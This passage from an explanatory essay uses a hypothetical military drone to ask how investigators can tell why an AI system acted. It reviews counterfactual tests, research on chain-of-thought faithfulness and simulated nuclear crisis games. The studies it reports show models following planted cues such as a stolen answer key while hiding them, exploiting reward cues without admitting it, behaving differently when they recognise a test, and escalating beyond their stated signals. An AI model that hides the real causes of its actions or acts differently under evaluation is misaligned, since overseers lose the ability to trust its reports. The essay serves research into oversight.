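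Real systems also make mistakes, so analysts often assume that an agent chooses better options more often than worse ones, but doesn't always choose the best. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) provides a framework for determining which rewards analysts can distinguish using such a model of behaviour. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Ramachandran and Amir, combines prior knowledge with the observed actions to assign each candidate reward a probability. Both approaches need a model of how the agent turns its reward into behaviour.

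### When the observer does not know how the agent plans

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examined what happens without such a model. They describe a person as a reward plus a planner, which is whatever turns the reward into behaviour, mistakes included. Behaviour reveals only what the two produce together. In the drone's case, all of these pairs would produce exactly the behaviour on record:

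- The reward is zero, and the planner outputs this behaviour whatever the reward is.
- The drone earns a point for each thing it in fact does, and the planner takes whatever earns most at once.
- The drone loses a point for each thing it in fact does, and the planner always takes the worst option.

Every plausible combination of goal and planner has an opposite that would produce the same behaviour. If the drone's behaviour is consistent with seeking threats competently, it is equally consistent with trying to avoid them using a planner that reverses every preference.

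Choosing the simplest pair does not rule out the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of it. Any pair that reproduces the behaviour can be used to compute it, so no such pair can have a program much shorter than the shortest one that produces the behaviour. The three absurd pairs need only a few lines more than that, which puts them near the minimum. A believable account of a person needs a longer program, because it also has to specify where the person errs and by how much. Simplicity cannot exclude the mirror image of a believable pair either, because it adds only two minus signs. Observing the agent in more environments does not necessarily help.

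The proof covers the absurd pairs and the mirror images, but Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that believable accounts are longer. They support this with evidence such as the fact that people from different cultures judge the same behaviour differently. They also concede that program length depends on the programming language, and that one could invent a language in which the believable pair is the shortest. Their result therefore assumes a "reasonable" language, which nobody has precisely defined.

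Armstrong and Mindermann propose solving the problem by adding assumptions. People infer each other's goals every day and often agree, so they must share beliefs about what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a small set of these beliefs will be enough. For a machine, some of the assumptions can come from engineering. If the drone's route planner is a separate component, an engineer can give it a different reward and see whether the route changes. If it does, the planner responds to its reward. An engineer can't run this test when training has merged the reward and the planner into one network.

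The result is also less damaging here because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. An operator who knew this about the drone could predict what it will do at the next village without choosing between a believable account and its mirror image, since both give the same predictions. The choice matters to someone who wants to satisfy an agent's preferences, which is the use Armstrong and Mindermann had in mind. The drone's operator has a more basic problem, because he doesn't know what the drone would have done if the scene had been different.

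### What an experiment adds

An investigator can find out a machine's motive by changing its situation and observing how it behaves. Amin and Singh showed in 2016 that such experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal completely, but their proof requires an agent that observes everything relevant, maximises its reward perfectly and keeps the same goal in new environments. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, consider these conditions unlikely to hold for language-model agents. Investigators can more modestly try to find out which factors made a difference to one action.

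For that purpose, the effect of a factor is

effect = P(action with the factor) − P(action with it removed)

where P is the probability of the action, which the investigator estimates from repeated runs. Suppose that the drone circles the building in 27 of 30 reruns of the original flight. When the investigator lowers the threat score to an ordinary value, it circles in 12. The score therefore has an effect of 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. When he restores the score and replaces the odd roof with a familiar one, the drone circles in 15, so the roof's unfamiliarity has an effect of 0.4. Removing the evening shadow leaves 26 circles, an effect of about 0.03.

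An explanation is accurate if every factor it names has a substantial effect, and complete if it names every factor that has one. "Checking possible threat" is accurate in this example but incomplete, because it omits the unfamiliar roof. "Checking an odd shadow" would be inaccurate. Someone has to decide in advance what counts as substantial, and the number of runs limits how small an effect can be reliably detected. With 30 runs in each condition and the same true rate of about one half in both, the observed rates will differ by 25 percentage points or more about one time in twenty by chance.

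If either of two factors is enough by itself to produce the behaviour, the investigator also has to remove both at once. Removing only the threat score might lower the rate from 0.9 to 0.88, and removing only the roof's novelty might lower it to 0.87, while removing both might lower it to 0.05.

The investigator also has to choose what "removed" means. Deleting the building leaves an empty plot, which may be even more novel to the drone than the building was. Replacing the building with an ordinary house changes less, but it may alter the threat score as well as the novelty. Each rerun should change as little as possible besides the factor being tested, and the investigator should check what else his edit has changed.

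### Replaying the detour

The investigator can test whether the drone is looking for the sake of the task or for novelty by telling it beforehand whether there is an ambush. A drone that was looking to avoid a false report now has nothing to learn from the building, so it should stay on the road. Suppose that it still leaves the road with probability 0.05, through some error. A drone rewarded for novelty should leave the road with probability 0.9 despite the briefing, because the roof is still unfamiliar.

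If the drone makes the detour in one such run, the result is 0.9 / 0.05 = 18 times as probable under a novelty reward as under task-driven looking. The investigator should therefore multiply his initial odds in favour of novelty by 18. If he had thought task-driven looking three times as likely as novelty, he should now favour novelty by 6 to 1. If the drone instead stays on the road, the result is 0.95 / 0.1 = 9.5 times as probable under task-driven looking as under a novelty reward.

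A learned attraction to flat-roofed buildings would also persist after the briefing, since it does not depend on doubt about an ambush. If it also produces a detour with probability 0.9, the first test cannot distinguish it from novelty. The investigator therefore needs a second test that replaces the building with an equally unfamiliar object of a different type, such as a crashed glider. A third test uses a familiar flat-roofed building, which keeps the roof type but removes the novelty. In all three tests, the drone is briefed on whether there is an ambush.

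| Motive | Original building | Equally unfamiliar glider | Familiar flat-roofed building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking for the sake of the task | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Reward for novelty | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| Attraction to flat roofs | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.9 |

Suppose the drone leaves the road for both the original building and the glider. If the three motives were equally likely at the start and there are no others, the probability that its motive is novelty is now about 94%. But a drone attracted to anything made of metal might also leave the road for both, and the calculation would still give novelty a probability of about 94% because it leaves that motive out.

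The odds are only as reliable as the probabilities used to calculate them. Engineers could estimate these probabilities by training drones with known rewards and running them through the same tests. If task-driven drones turned out to distrust a briefing and check anyway with probability 0.3, the first detour would favour novelty by only 3 to 1.

Repeated runs add evidence only if they are independent. If one detour gives odds of 18 to 1, two independent detours give odds of 18 × 18 = 324 to 1. But if the drone's software always gives the same output for the same input, repeating a run a hundred times provides no more evidence than doing it once. The investigator should therefore vary details that ought not to matter, such as the wind or the starting point. Even then, one mistake can affect every run. If the drone never understood the briefing, all its detours are consistent with task-driven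 looking.

The investigator also has to restore the drone to its earlier condition for the replay, with the same software, memory and sensor data. If a drone has a novelty reward and learns in flight, the roof will be familiar to it the second time, and an investigator who leaves the new memory in place would wrongly rule out novelty as the cause. The replay should also include any sensor faults. If the positioning was off by 80 metres, the investigator should first reproduce the error, then correct it to see whether the detour disappears. A replay like this needs records that the drone may not have kept.

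Finally, each row of the table assumes that the drone has only one motive at a time. A drone with a weak novelty reward and a real need to check the road might make the detour in 40% of briefed runs, which fits none of the rows. The investigator should then report the size of each effect rather than choose one motive.

### Testing explanations of language models

Language models suit this method because an investigator can cheaply edit the text they received and sample new answers. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes CHIVE, a procedure that automates the method. The paper defines a good explanation as one that helps someone predict how the model would behave if the input were different. Its explanations cover only which parts of the input matter, not the computation inside the model or the training data that shaped it.

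The procedure first runs a model on a large set of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and samples 30 responses to each. An AI investigator, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and picks out behaviour that seems unexpected and occurs at least 30% of the time. It writes a yes-or-no question that identifies the behaviour, and a different model applies that question to every later response. The investigator then edits the prompt, usually 10 to 15 times, samples 30 new responses to each edited version and compares how often the behaviour occurs. A judge scores how well the experiments support each explanation, and Karvonen and colleagues keep only the explanations with high scores.

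In 26 of 30 responses, Google's Gemma-3-27B incorrectly gave the range of a short function, randomNum(10, 2), as 2 to 9. The correct range is 2 to 11. After the investigator renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in 1 of 30 responses. With the original names, the model gave the range they suggested even though it had traced the arithmetic correctly.

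Other edits ruled out rival explanations. The mistake persisted in 93% of responses when the function appeared without the surrounding code, and in 73% when a comment explained what the parameters did. But replacing the name "max" alone cut the error rate by about 70 percentage points, replacing "min" alone cut it by about 80, and replacing both cut it by about 84. The separate effects add up to far more than the joint effect because the mistake depended on the two names appearing together. An investigator therefore cannot simply divide responsibility among causes in proportion to their separate effects.

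A case involving software tools is closer to what an inquiry into an agent would face. A user asked what goals video streamers set, without naming any channel, and Gemma requested data for the channel "xqc". The name was in the prompt as the default setting of an unrelated tool, and the behaviour stopped when the investigator changed that default. Judging by the request alone, Gemma seemed to have chosen a famous streamer. If a language model had planned the drone's detour, a default coordinate in a tool's documentation could have caused it in the same way.

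A model's written reasoning can also omit a cause that a rerun with altered input reveals. The model Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning switched on, chose *Phineas and Ferb* from a list of 14 television shows in all 30 responses, and its reasoning cited the show's popularity. The show was first on the list, and when the investigator moved it to the end, the model chose it in 4 of 30 responses.

Karvonen and colleagues then used these experiments to test other ways of explaining behaviour. They turned the results into claims that a given edit would change a behaviour. A claim counted as true if the edit had changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15. After they removed vague mechanisms, edits that changed several things at once and results that did not recur, 1,294 claims about Gemma remained. An AI predictor read the original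 exchange and estimated how likely each claim was to be true. When they gave it one true and one false claim, it rated the true one higher about 81% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

They next gave the predictor access to Gemma's internal activity through three interpretability tools, which describe that activity in words or break it into labelled features. None of the tools improved its score. Two other predictors from different companies did no better with the tools, and one did markedly worse with two of them. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but those from the most readable tool presented one as the cause of the other for only 3 of 479 true claims. The predictor was not allowed to change the model's internals, so the result is not evidence against methods that change them.

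Training had more success. Qwen3-8B and a much larger model, each trained on claims about its own behaviour, learned to predict the effects of new edits almost exactly as well as a stronger outside model. The training also carried over to prompts from a different source and to experiments with planted hints. But another model trained on the same claims about Qwen3-8B predicted its behaviour equally well, so Qwen3-8B did not seem to be using private knowledge of itself. Training the models to write open explanations was less successful. The explanations helped weak readers but misled strong ones, because they confidently named specific causes that were often wrong.

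An investigation costs one or two dollars in fees for the investigator model, so any army that runs a language-model agent could afford this kind of test. But the procedure skips rare behaviour, which is often what an inquiry is about. Its 30% minimum would exclude a drone that leaves its route once in fifty flights. It also leaves out effects between 15 and 50 points, which makes causes look more clear-cut than they are. AI judges did much of the sorting, and Karvonen and colleagues treat the written explanations as possibly wrong or incomplete, relying only on the measured rates.

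They also described four puzzling behaviours from earlier research to two language models, without giving the causes that an interpretability tool had helped to find. In each case, the known cause was among a model's first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. Possible motives for the drone's detour are similarly easy to list, and most of the difficulty is in telling them apart.

### Measuring how far a system pursues a goal

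Related research tries to measure goal-directedness, which is how consistently a system acts to bring about a given goal. Arghal and colleagues review several proposals. MacDermott and colleagues quantify Dennett's intentional stance by scoring a goal on how well it predicts the system's behaviour. Everitt and colleagues take into account what the system is able to do, so that a failure caused by lack of ability is not mistaken for a lack of interest in the goal. Critics reply that behavioural measures work poorly when goals are vague or the agent is uncertain. Bellot and colleagues have proved that errors in an agent's model of its environment limit what anyone can infer about its goals.

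Arghal and colleagues found behaviour in a language model that closely resembles the drone's possible attraction to flat roofs. They asked the model, GPT-OSS-20B, to move one square at a time through a small maze to a goal square. In some mazes a locked door blocked the way, and the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. The researchers then removed the door but left the key, which now had no use. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key.

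The effect was modest. About 97% of the model's moves in those mazes were still optimal. Another set of mazes had two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs and reached the goal in 71%, compared with 76% in matching mazes without a key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from descriptions of games that keys lead to progress, and that the instruction did not fully suppress this association. Exposing such an association in a drone would require testing it in a matching scene without the object that attracts it.

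The same study shows how a false belief can look like a different goal. The researchers trained a separate program to use the model's internal activity to reconstruct the maze as the model represented it, including the positions of the model, the walls and the goal. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right in the reconstructed one. The reconstruction was coarse, and altering the internal activity did not reliably change what the model did, so the researchers leave open whether those representations caused the moves. Still, the result is a reason not to treat every departure from a route as a sign of a hidden motive.

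### When the machine recognises a test

All these experiments assume that a system behaves in the replay as it would in the field, but it may not if it can tell the two apart. A language-model agent might infer from a tidy, invented scenario that someone is evaluating it, and behave more cautiously. A drone can behave differently without inferring that it is being tested. If simulated roofs lack some texture that drew it to real ones, it will stay on the road in every replay, and the operator will wrongly conclude that the fault has gone.

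In the worked example, suppose that a novelty-driven drone sometimes recognises the briefed replay and then behaves like a task-driven drone, leaving the road with probability 0.05. If it recognises half of all replays, its overall chance of a detour falls from 0.9 to 0.475. A detour still favours novelty by 9.5 to 1, but staying on the road now favours task-driven looking by only 1.8 to 1, down from 9.5 to 1. If it recognises nine replays in ten, a detour favours novelty by 2.7 to 1 and staying on the road favours task-driven looking by 1.1 to 1. Good behaviour in a test therefore loses its value as evidence much faster than bad behaviour does.

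An investigator can check the replay method by running the original flight with nothing changed. If the drone circled the building in the field but never does so in the unedited replay, the replay is missing something, and the edited versions cannot be trusted. He can also measure whether signs of a test change what the system does. For an agent, he might run the same mission with and without an obviously fictional place name and compare its actions.

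This works only for signs that the investigator thinks of. Karvonen and colleagues suggest applying their procedure to models' awareness of being evaluated, but they also give unspoken awareness as an example of a cause with no clean counterfactual. To remove that awareness, the investigator would have to make the test indistinguishable from real use without knowing what the model uses to tell them apart.

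Records of ordinary missions partly avoid the problem of a machine recognising that it is being tested. If the drone has flown 200 routes, the investigator can compare how often it left the road near unfamiliar buildings and near familiar ones. But he did not choose where those buildings stood. If unfamiliar buildings were more common in dangerous districts, the comparison would not show whether the drone was responding to novelty or to threat, and he would need a controlled flight over real ground to separate them.

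## Does a language model's written reasoning give its real reasons?

If a language model planned the drone's detour and the army kept its chain of thought, the log might read: "Unmapped structure 300 metres north of the road, with a clear view of the convoy's route. Inspect it before continuing." This gives the operator far more information than "checking possible threat", and the model wrote it before the drone turned. But it may still leave out what caused the model to choose the building, or include steps that had no effect on the decision.

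### How a model produces its reasoning

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It chooses each token by passing the text so far through a fixed stack of layers, each of which does a limited amount of computation. It then adds the token to the text and repeats. The model produces both the chain of thought and the answer this way. Developers can get a chain of thought by asking the model to think step by step, or by rewarding it in training when its reasoning ends in a correct answer.

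Writing out steps can help a model reach its answer. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how models reason, explains that the number of layers limits how many steps of reasoning a model can complete without writing anything down. Some problems, such as working out whether two points in a network are connected, need more steps as they grow, so a fixed number of layers cannot solve them at every size. A model that writes down an intermediate result can read it back when it produces the next token, so the text serves as an external memory. Researchers have found components that read "Step 4" in the model's own output to write "Step 5". A planner that has to order twelve waypoints within a fuel limit might need to write out its working in the same way.

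Models also work out a great deal that they never write down. When a question requires two facts, a model can find the first in its early layers, use it in later ones and output only the answer. It may also have learned to associate the question directly with the answer, skipping the middle step. Pan and colleagues report that in one study, performance fell by nearly a factor of three when such shortcuts were unavailable. Written reasoning helps mainly with mathematics and symbolic logic, and often adds almost nothing on general-knowledge questions.

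Training may not make the written reasoning match the computation more closely. If developers reward only the final answer, they put no direct pressure on the model to keep its reasoning complete or readable. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained this way and produced reasoning that mixed languages and was hard to follow. A chain of thought can therefore be part of the computation and still be an incomplete account of it. The drone's planner may have needed the text to calculate its fuel, but an odd roof could have influenced its plan without being mentioned in the text.

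### The hint experiment

To find out whether reasoning omits a cause, researchers need to know what the cause was. In a hint experiment they plant one, which makes it a special case of the counterfactual test:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask the question again with an added cue that favours one answer, usually a wrong one. The cue might be a remark that an expert prefers it.
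3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the cued answer.
4. Count how many of the chains of thought in those cases acknowledge the cue.

The result is

acknowledgement rate = switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the cue / all answers that switched to the cue

Suppose an investigator gives the drone's planner 100 survey problems, each with four possible routes, and makes sure that route C is a poor choice in every one. He then repeats the problems with the added line "The battalion commander favours route C". The planner switches to C in 40 cases. Its reasoning acknowledges the commander's preference in 10 of these and cites only terrain in the other 30, so the acknowledgement rate is 10/40, or 25%. An officer who read those 30 logs would find a sensible argument about terrain and no sign that the commander's preference had changed the route.

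Some of those 40 switches may have happened by chance. If the planner also moves to C in 4 cases when the added line is an irrelevant remark about the weather, only about 36 switches are due to the commander, and the rate is closer to 10/36, or 28%. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using open-ended questions, where a model is unlikely to give the cued wrong answer by chance. It also keeps only questions that the model answered correctly without the cue, so that its ordinary mistakes do not count as switches.

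The experiment tests only the causes that someone thought to plant. Even if the planner's reasoning acknowledged the commander in all 40 cases, it might still omit a cause that nobody planted, such as a tendency to favor flat roofs.

### What the experiments have found

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts several of the early results, which date from 2023. In one study, Miles Turpin and colleagues arranged the options in a prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose B when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their explanations gave detailed arguments for whichever option the models had chosen and never mentioned its position.

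In the same year, Tamera Lanham and colleagues altered the model's written reasoning instead of the question. They cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or reworded it, and checked whether the answer changed. An answer that stayed the same despite ruined reasoning had not depended on it. They found that how much answers depended on the reasoning varied greatly from task to task.

Yanda Chen and colleagues ran the hint experiment in 2025 on models trained to reason at length before they answer. When a cue changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Chains of thought that omitted the cue tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so an operator should not assume that a long explanation is complete. In the same study, models that had learned in training to exploit such cues for reward acknowledged doing so less than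 2% of the time.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports the largest of the 2026 experiments, which tested 12 open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download. The models answered 498 multiple-choice questions from two academic benchmarks, with six kinds of cue, for a total of 41,832 runs. One cue was a claim that a Stanford professor favoured the wrong answer, and another was a claim that the model had chosen that answer in an earlier conversation. Three others presented the answer as part of the question's metadata, as the one the automatic grader would mark correct, or as the product of unauthorised access to the answer key. The sixth changed the order of the options and added no text. The average rate at which a model followed the cues ranged from 20% to 45%.

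The five written cues led models to switch their answers 10,276 times, and the reasoning acknowledged the cue in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size did not reliably predict the rate, which was 56.3% for one model with 32 billion parameters and 81.0% for another of the same size. An army would therefore have to test the specific model it plans to use.

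Models also acknowledged some kinds of cue more often than others. They acknowledged the stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, the professor 53.9% and their own supposed earlier answer only 35.5%. Similarly, an agent that remembers past missions may keep labelling a building suspicious because it did so before, but justify the label with new arguments about sightlines.

*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) reports much lower rates. The 11 models tested in December 2025 mentioned the hint in 394 of 1,908 trials, or 20.7%. GPT-5.2 did so in 2.0% of its trials and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 48.5%. When the models were told that someone was monitoring their reasoning, the overall rate was 21.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

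Mehta also told the models to check each question for hints and report any they noticed. The models then mentioned the hint every time there was one, but they also appeared to report hints in 68.2% of control trials, which contained none. In a separate test, accuracy fell by 15.9 percentage points. Some of those apparent reports may come from the scoring, which searched for words including "hint", "notice" and "metadata", so a model that replied "I notice no hints" could have counted as reporting one. Even so, an operator who orders a planner to list every influence on its decision should also test it on cases where there is nothing to report.

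### Why the rates differ

The published rates for a single model, DeepSeek-R1, run from 32% to 95%:

| Study | Cases counted | Method of scoring | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mehta | All trials with a hint | Word search | 32.3% |
| Chen and colleagues | Answers that switched to the cue | Language-model judge | 39% |
| Young | Answers that switched to the cue | Language-model judge | 74.8% |
| Young | Answers that switched to the cue | Word search, then a panel of language models | 94.8% |

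Mehta's figure includes trials in which the model ignored the hint. If the drone's planner mentions the commander in 6 of the 60 cases where it did not switch, the rate over all 100 cases is 16%, although the planner has not changed. If the planner ignores the commander's line and does not mention it, it has left out nothing that affected the route.

The cues also differ in wording. Young suggests that his were more explicit than those of Chen and colleagues, and so easier for a model to put into words. He also suggests that DeepSeek's model may have changed between the two experiments. Whether a hint is helpful or harmful may also matter. In a study of 445 logic puzzles that Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time.

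The scoring method alone can have a large effect on the result. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) applied three methods to the same 10,276 switched answers. A search for phrases such as "the professor suggested" counted 74.4% as acknowledging the cue. When three language models reviewed the cases the search had missed, the figure rose to 82.6%. A separate judge, Claude Sonnet 4, counted only answers whose reasoning gave the cue as a reason for the answer, which came to 69.7%.

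The methods' results differed most in cases where a professor had suggested an answer. The search combined with the panel found an acknowledgement in 97.3% of those cases, and the separate judge found one in 53.9%. In a typical disputed case, the model writes that the professor suggested B and that, after careful analysis, it also arrives at B. The search counts this as an acknowledgement because the text mentions the professor, but the judge does not because the model attributes its answer to its own analysis.

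Young considers both readings defensible, but the stricter one suits an inquiry better. The researcher already knows that adding the professor changed the answer, so text that attributes the answer to independent analysis is misleading about the cause. The drone's planner might write, "Headquarters suspects this building. Having studied the images independently, I agree that it needs inspection." If the detour disappears when the investigator deletes headquarters' suspicion, then the log includes the cause but misrepresents its role.

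The stricter judge also makes questionable decisions. It counted a vague remark about the "expected format" of an answer as a reference to planted metadata, and Young had no human labels to check it against. The models' ranking depends on the method used. Qwen3.5-27B came first of the 12 under the search and panel, but seventh under the separate judge. An army buying the "most faithful" model might therefore choose a different one depending on which published ranking it used.

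Which text the researcher reads also matters. Many models write a long chain of thought and then a separate, shorter answer for the user. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young searched both texts in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a cue. Words related to the cue appeared only in the chain of thought in 55.4% of cases, in both texts in 32.4%, only in the answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, they appeared in 93% of the chains of thought but in none of the answers.

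These figures are rough because the search terms included ordinary words such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which a model might use without referring to the cue. But such uses can't explain all of the gap between the two texts, which is too wide. If the drone's operator receives only the final message, he misses much of the information in the chain of thought, so the army should store both.

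### Is written reasoning an explanation?

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is not enough to explain a model's output. They require each step to matter to the conclusion, the conclusion to depend on the steps, and the text to disclose every important cause, though not every internal operation. They would also like the reasoning to be sound, although a text can faithfully report bad reasoning.

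A model's written reasoning can fail each requirement. In a trigonometry problem that came with the hint "the answer is 4", a Claude model wrote out a derivation that arrived at 4. Researchers who traced its internal computation found that it had worked backwards from the hint and invented an intermediate value of 0.8 that would lead to 4. A model can also make a mistake in its written reasoning and correct it without saying so. It might calculate the long side of a triangle as 16, then use the correct value of 13 to add up the perimeter. A reader who followed the written steps would get a different answer than the model did.

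Barez and colleagues worry that engineers rely on a model's written reasoning anyway. They collected 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought and used GPT-4o to sort them by the claims they made. In about 22% of the papers, the method or safety case depended on treating the text as an account of the model's internal reasoning. Among papers on autonomous systems, the share was 14 of 37. These shares are estimates, because the sample is small and GPT-4o sorted the papers from excerpts.

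Others put more trust in written reasoning when the task is hard. Sydney Von Arx and colleagues at METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, argued in 2025 that a chain of thought can be informative even where hint experiments find it unfaithful. Scott Emmons, Erik Jenner and colleagues made a related argument that year. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) summarises their shared claim as the view that reasoning tends to be faithful if the model needs it to perform the task. The limits that Pan and colleagues describe give a reason to expect this. If a problem has more steps than the model can complete internally, the model has to write out some of its working, where a person can read it.

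The two sides largely rely on evidence about different situations. A model can follow "the professor prefers B" without writing anything, so hint experiments test cases where a model least needs written reasoning. They show that a model can omit a simple influence, but they are weak evidence about whether it could hide the steps of a long calculation. Barez and colleagues recommend that people keep using chains of thought for communication and monitoring, and object only to treating them as explanations without further checks. They also acknowledge Zaman and Srivastava's criticism that hint experiments can overstate unfaithfulness because reasoning may be faithful without mentioning the hint.

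The claim about hard tasks is less reassuring than it seems when the question is about motive. The planner may be unable to fit a building into a twelve-point route without writing down distances and fuel, so the log will probably show how it planned the detour. But it may decide that the building is worth a visit without writing out any reasoning. An investigator could therefore have a faithful record of the route calculation that doesn't show why the planner included the building.

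He can test how much the detour depended on the written reasoning by running the planner with that reasoning switched off. If the planner still sends the drone to the building in 27 of 30 runs, it did not need the written reasoning to choose the detour, and the log is weak evidence of why it chose it. If the detours disappear, the text probably helped cause them. Even then, the text may omit a cause, and switching off the reasoning may have changed the model's behavior in other ways.

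### Settled answers and misread steps

Du and colleagues measured the effect of individual steps. They stopped a model at each point in its reasoning, let it continue 50 times from there, and recorded how often it reached its original answer. The importance of a step, which they call its advantage, is

advantage = P(same answer, continuing after the step) − P(same answer, continuing from just before it)

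Suppose the drone's planner chooses the detour in 20 of 50 continuations before it writes "It has a clear view of the convoy's route", and in 45 of 50 afterwards. That sentence's advantage is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. If the next sentence is "Fuel is sufficient" and the count stays at 45, the advantage of "Fuel is sufficient" is 0.

Steps that look alike can differ greatly on this measure. In one geometry problem, a model twice wrote that it might have made an error. The first time, this did not change its chance of reaching its final answer. The second time, the model found a wrong sign in a point's coordinates, and the chance rose from about 52% to about 94%. Important steps were rare. In one small model with its extended reasoning switched off, only 1.8% of steps clearly changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points.

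The results partly support both sides of the dispute. On hard competition problems, almost every response contained at least one important step, as one would expect if models need their reasoning there. Important steps were less common on easier problems. Du and colleagues also tested 100 everyday moral dilemmas with and without a cue suggesting an answer. The share of responses with an important step fell from 58% without the cue to 15% with it, and the model agreed with the cue 95% of the time. In most responses with the cue, no single step made a difference, even one that mentioned the cue.

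Du and colleagues conclude that models have effectively solved many problems before they begin to write. When they switched on extended reasoning in the small model, the share of responses in which it was likely from the first step onwards to reach the correct answer rose from 24% to 61%. However, the continuations contain reasoning too, so a model may be almost certain to reach an answer because it is almost certain to write the working that leads there. In one of their examples, the model has to evaluate the parts of a logical expression. Each step is necessary, but none has any advantage because the model would produce it anyway. Similarly, "Fuel is sufficient" might have an advantage of 0 in the drone's log even if the planner could not have approved the detour without checking the fuel.

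Studies of models' internal activity offer more direct evidence that reasoning can continue after a decision. Siddharth Boppana and colleagues found in 2026 that models often commit to an answer early and then keep writing reasoning that does not affect it. Another group that Young cites estimated that the text loses much of its influence on the answer after the first 70–85% of a chain of thought. If the drone's planner had settled on the detour in its second line, a later paragraph about sightlines would in effect be a post hoc explanation, even though the model wrote it before the drone moved.

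Readers are poor at telling which reasoning steps mattered. Du and colleagues asked language models to pick out the important steps from the text alone, and even the best model scored far below the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Models trained for the task did better when the reasoning had ended in a wrong answer. In those cases, 55–60% of the steps they were most confident about were important, compared with 8–16% when the answer was right.

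Du and colleagues did not test human readers, and most of their measurements come from small models solving mathematics problems. An officer reading a mission log may be better than a language model at identifying the sentence that influenced the decision, or he may pick the one that would have persuaded him. He could check his choice by running the planner from just before that sentence and from just after it, then comparing the decisions. A large difference would show that the sentence influenced the decision, although something missing from the log may have led the model to write it.

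### What models wrote and did in simulated nuclear crises

Most of this research uses exam questions. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) compared what models wrote with what they did in a military setting. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model wrote an assessment of the situation and a forecast of its rival's next move. It then chose a public signal of its intentions and a private action, which did not have to match the signal. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

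The models did what they had signaled about 70% of the time. Claude and GPT-5.2 were consistent in 72–75% of cases and Gemini in 50%. Claude was less consistent when the stakes were higher. Its signals matched 84% of its low-level actions, but 70% of its mid-level actions and 60% of its high-level actions were more aggressive than it had signaled.

These signals were messages to an enemy in a game that allowed bluffing, so the mismatches do not measure unfaithful reasoning. In one case, Claude signalled nuclear posturing but chose a strategic nuclear threat. Claude wrote in its private text that it was escalating well beyond the move it expected from its rival, and gave its territorial losses as the reason. The private text would have given an inquiry a much better account than the public signal, which on its own would have led investigators to badly misjudge what Claude was about to do.

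The private text could also mislead a commander into expecting restraint. In another game, Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" and escalated to the level of a strategic nuclear threat on the same turn. GPT-5.2 repeatedly described weaknesses in its own judgement and then carried on as before. Only a comparison of a model's actions with and without such doubts in its chain of thought could show whether they reduced escalation.

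In Payne's games, deadlines appeared to have a large effect on how far GPT-5.2 escalated. The median of its highest escalation levels was 175 in games without a deadline and 900 in games with one, on a scale where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war. Its reasoning mentioned the deadline in at least some cases, such as when it wrote of forcing a halt "before Turn 20". But the games with deadlines used different scenarios from those without, so the deadline was not the only difference between them. An investigator could adapt the hint experiment to this military decision by running one scenario with and without a deadline, keeping the games in which the model's action changed, and counting how often its reasoning gave the deadline as a reason.

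Another difficulty is that the outcome may not be what the model chose. In the "Turn 20" passage, GPT-5.2 described its move as "controlled" and limited to military targets, but the turn ended in all-out nuclear war. According to Payne's main text, the model chose a lesser nuclear campaign, and a random accident built into the simulation raised it to the maximum. According to a footnote, however, the model itself chose all-out war. If the footnote is right, the reasoning grossly misdescribed the action, but if the main text is right, much of the mismatch came from the simulation. To judge the drone's reasoning, an investigator would likewise need records of both the route the planner ordered and the route the drone flew.

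## Can a model say truthfully, when asked afterwards, why it acted?

After the drone lands, the operator can ask the language model that planned the detour why it chose that route. The model will almost certainly give a fluent answer, but the answer's reliability depends partly on what information from the flight the model still has.

### What the model has to go on

If the operator asks in the same session, the transcript is still in the model's context, so the model can reread its orders, its chain of thought and the threat score. It may also be able to use its activations, the numbers that its layers computed while it was planning. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu et al., 2026) points out that a model questioned in this way has access to reasoning that it never put into words. Experiments are needed to show whether the model uses that access.

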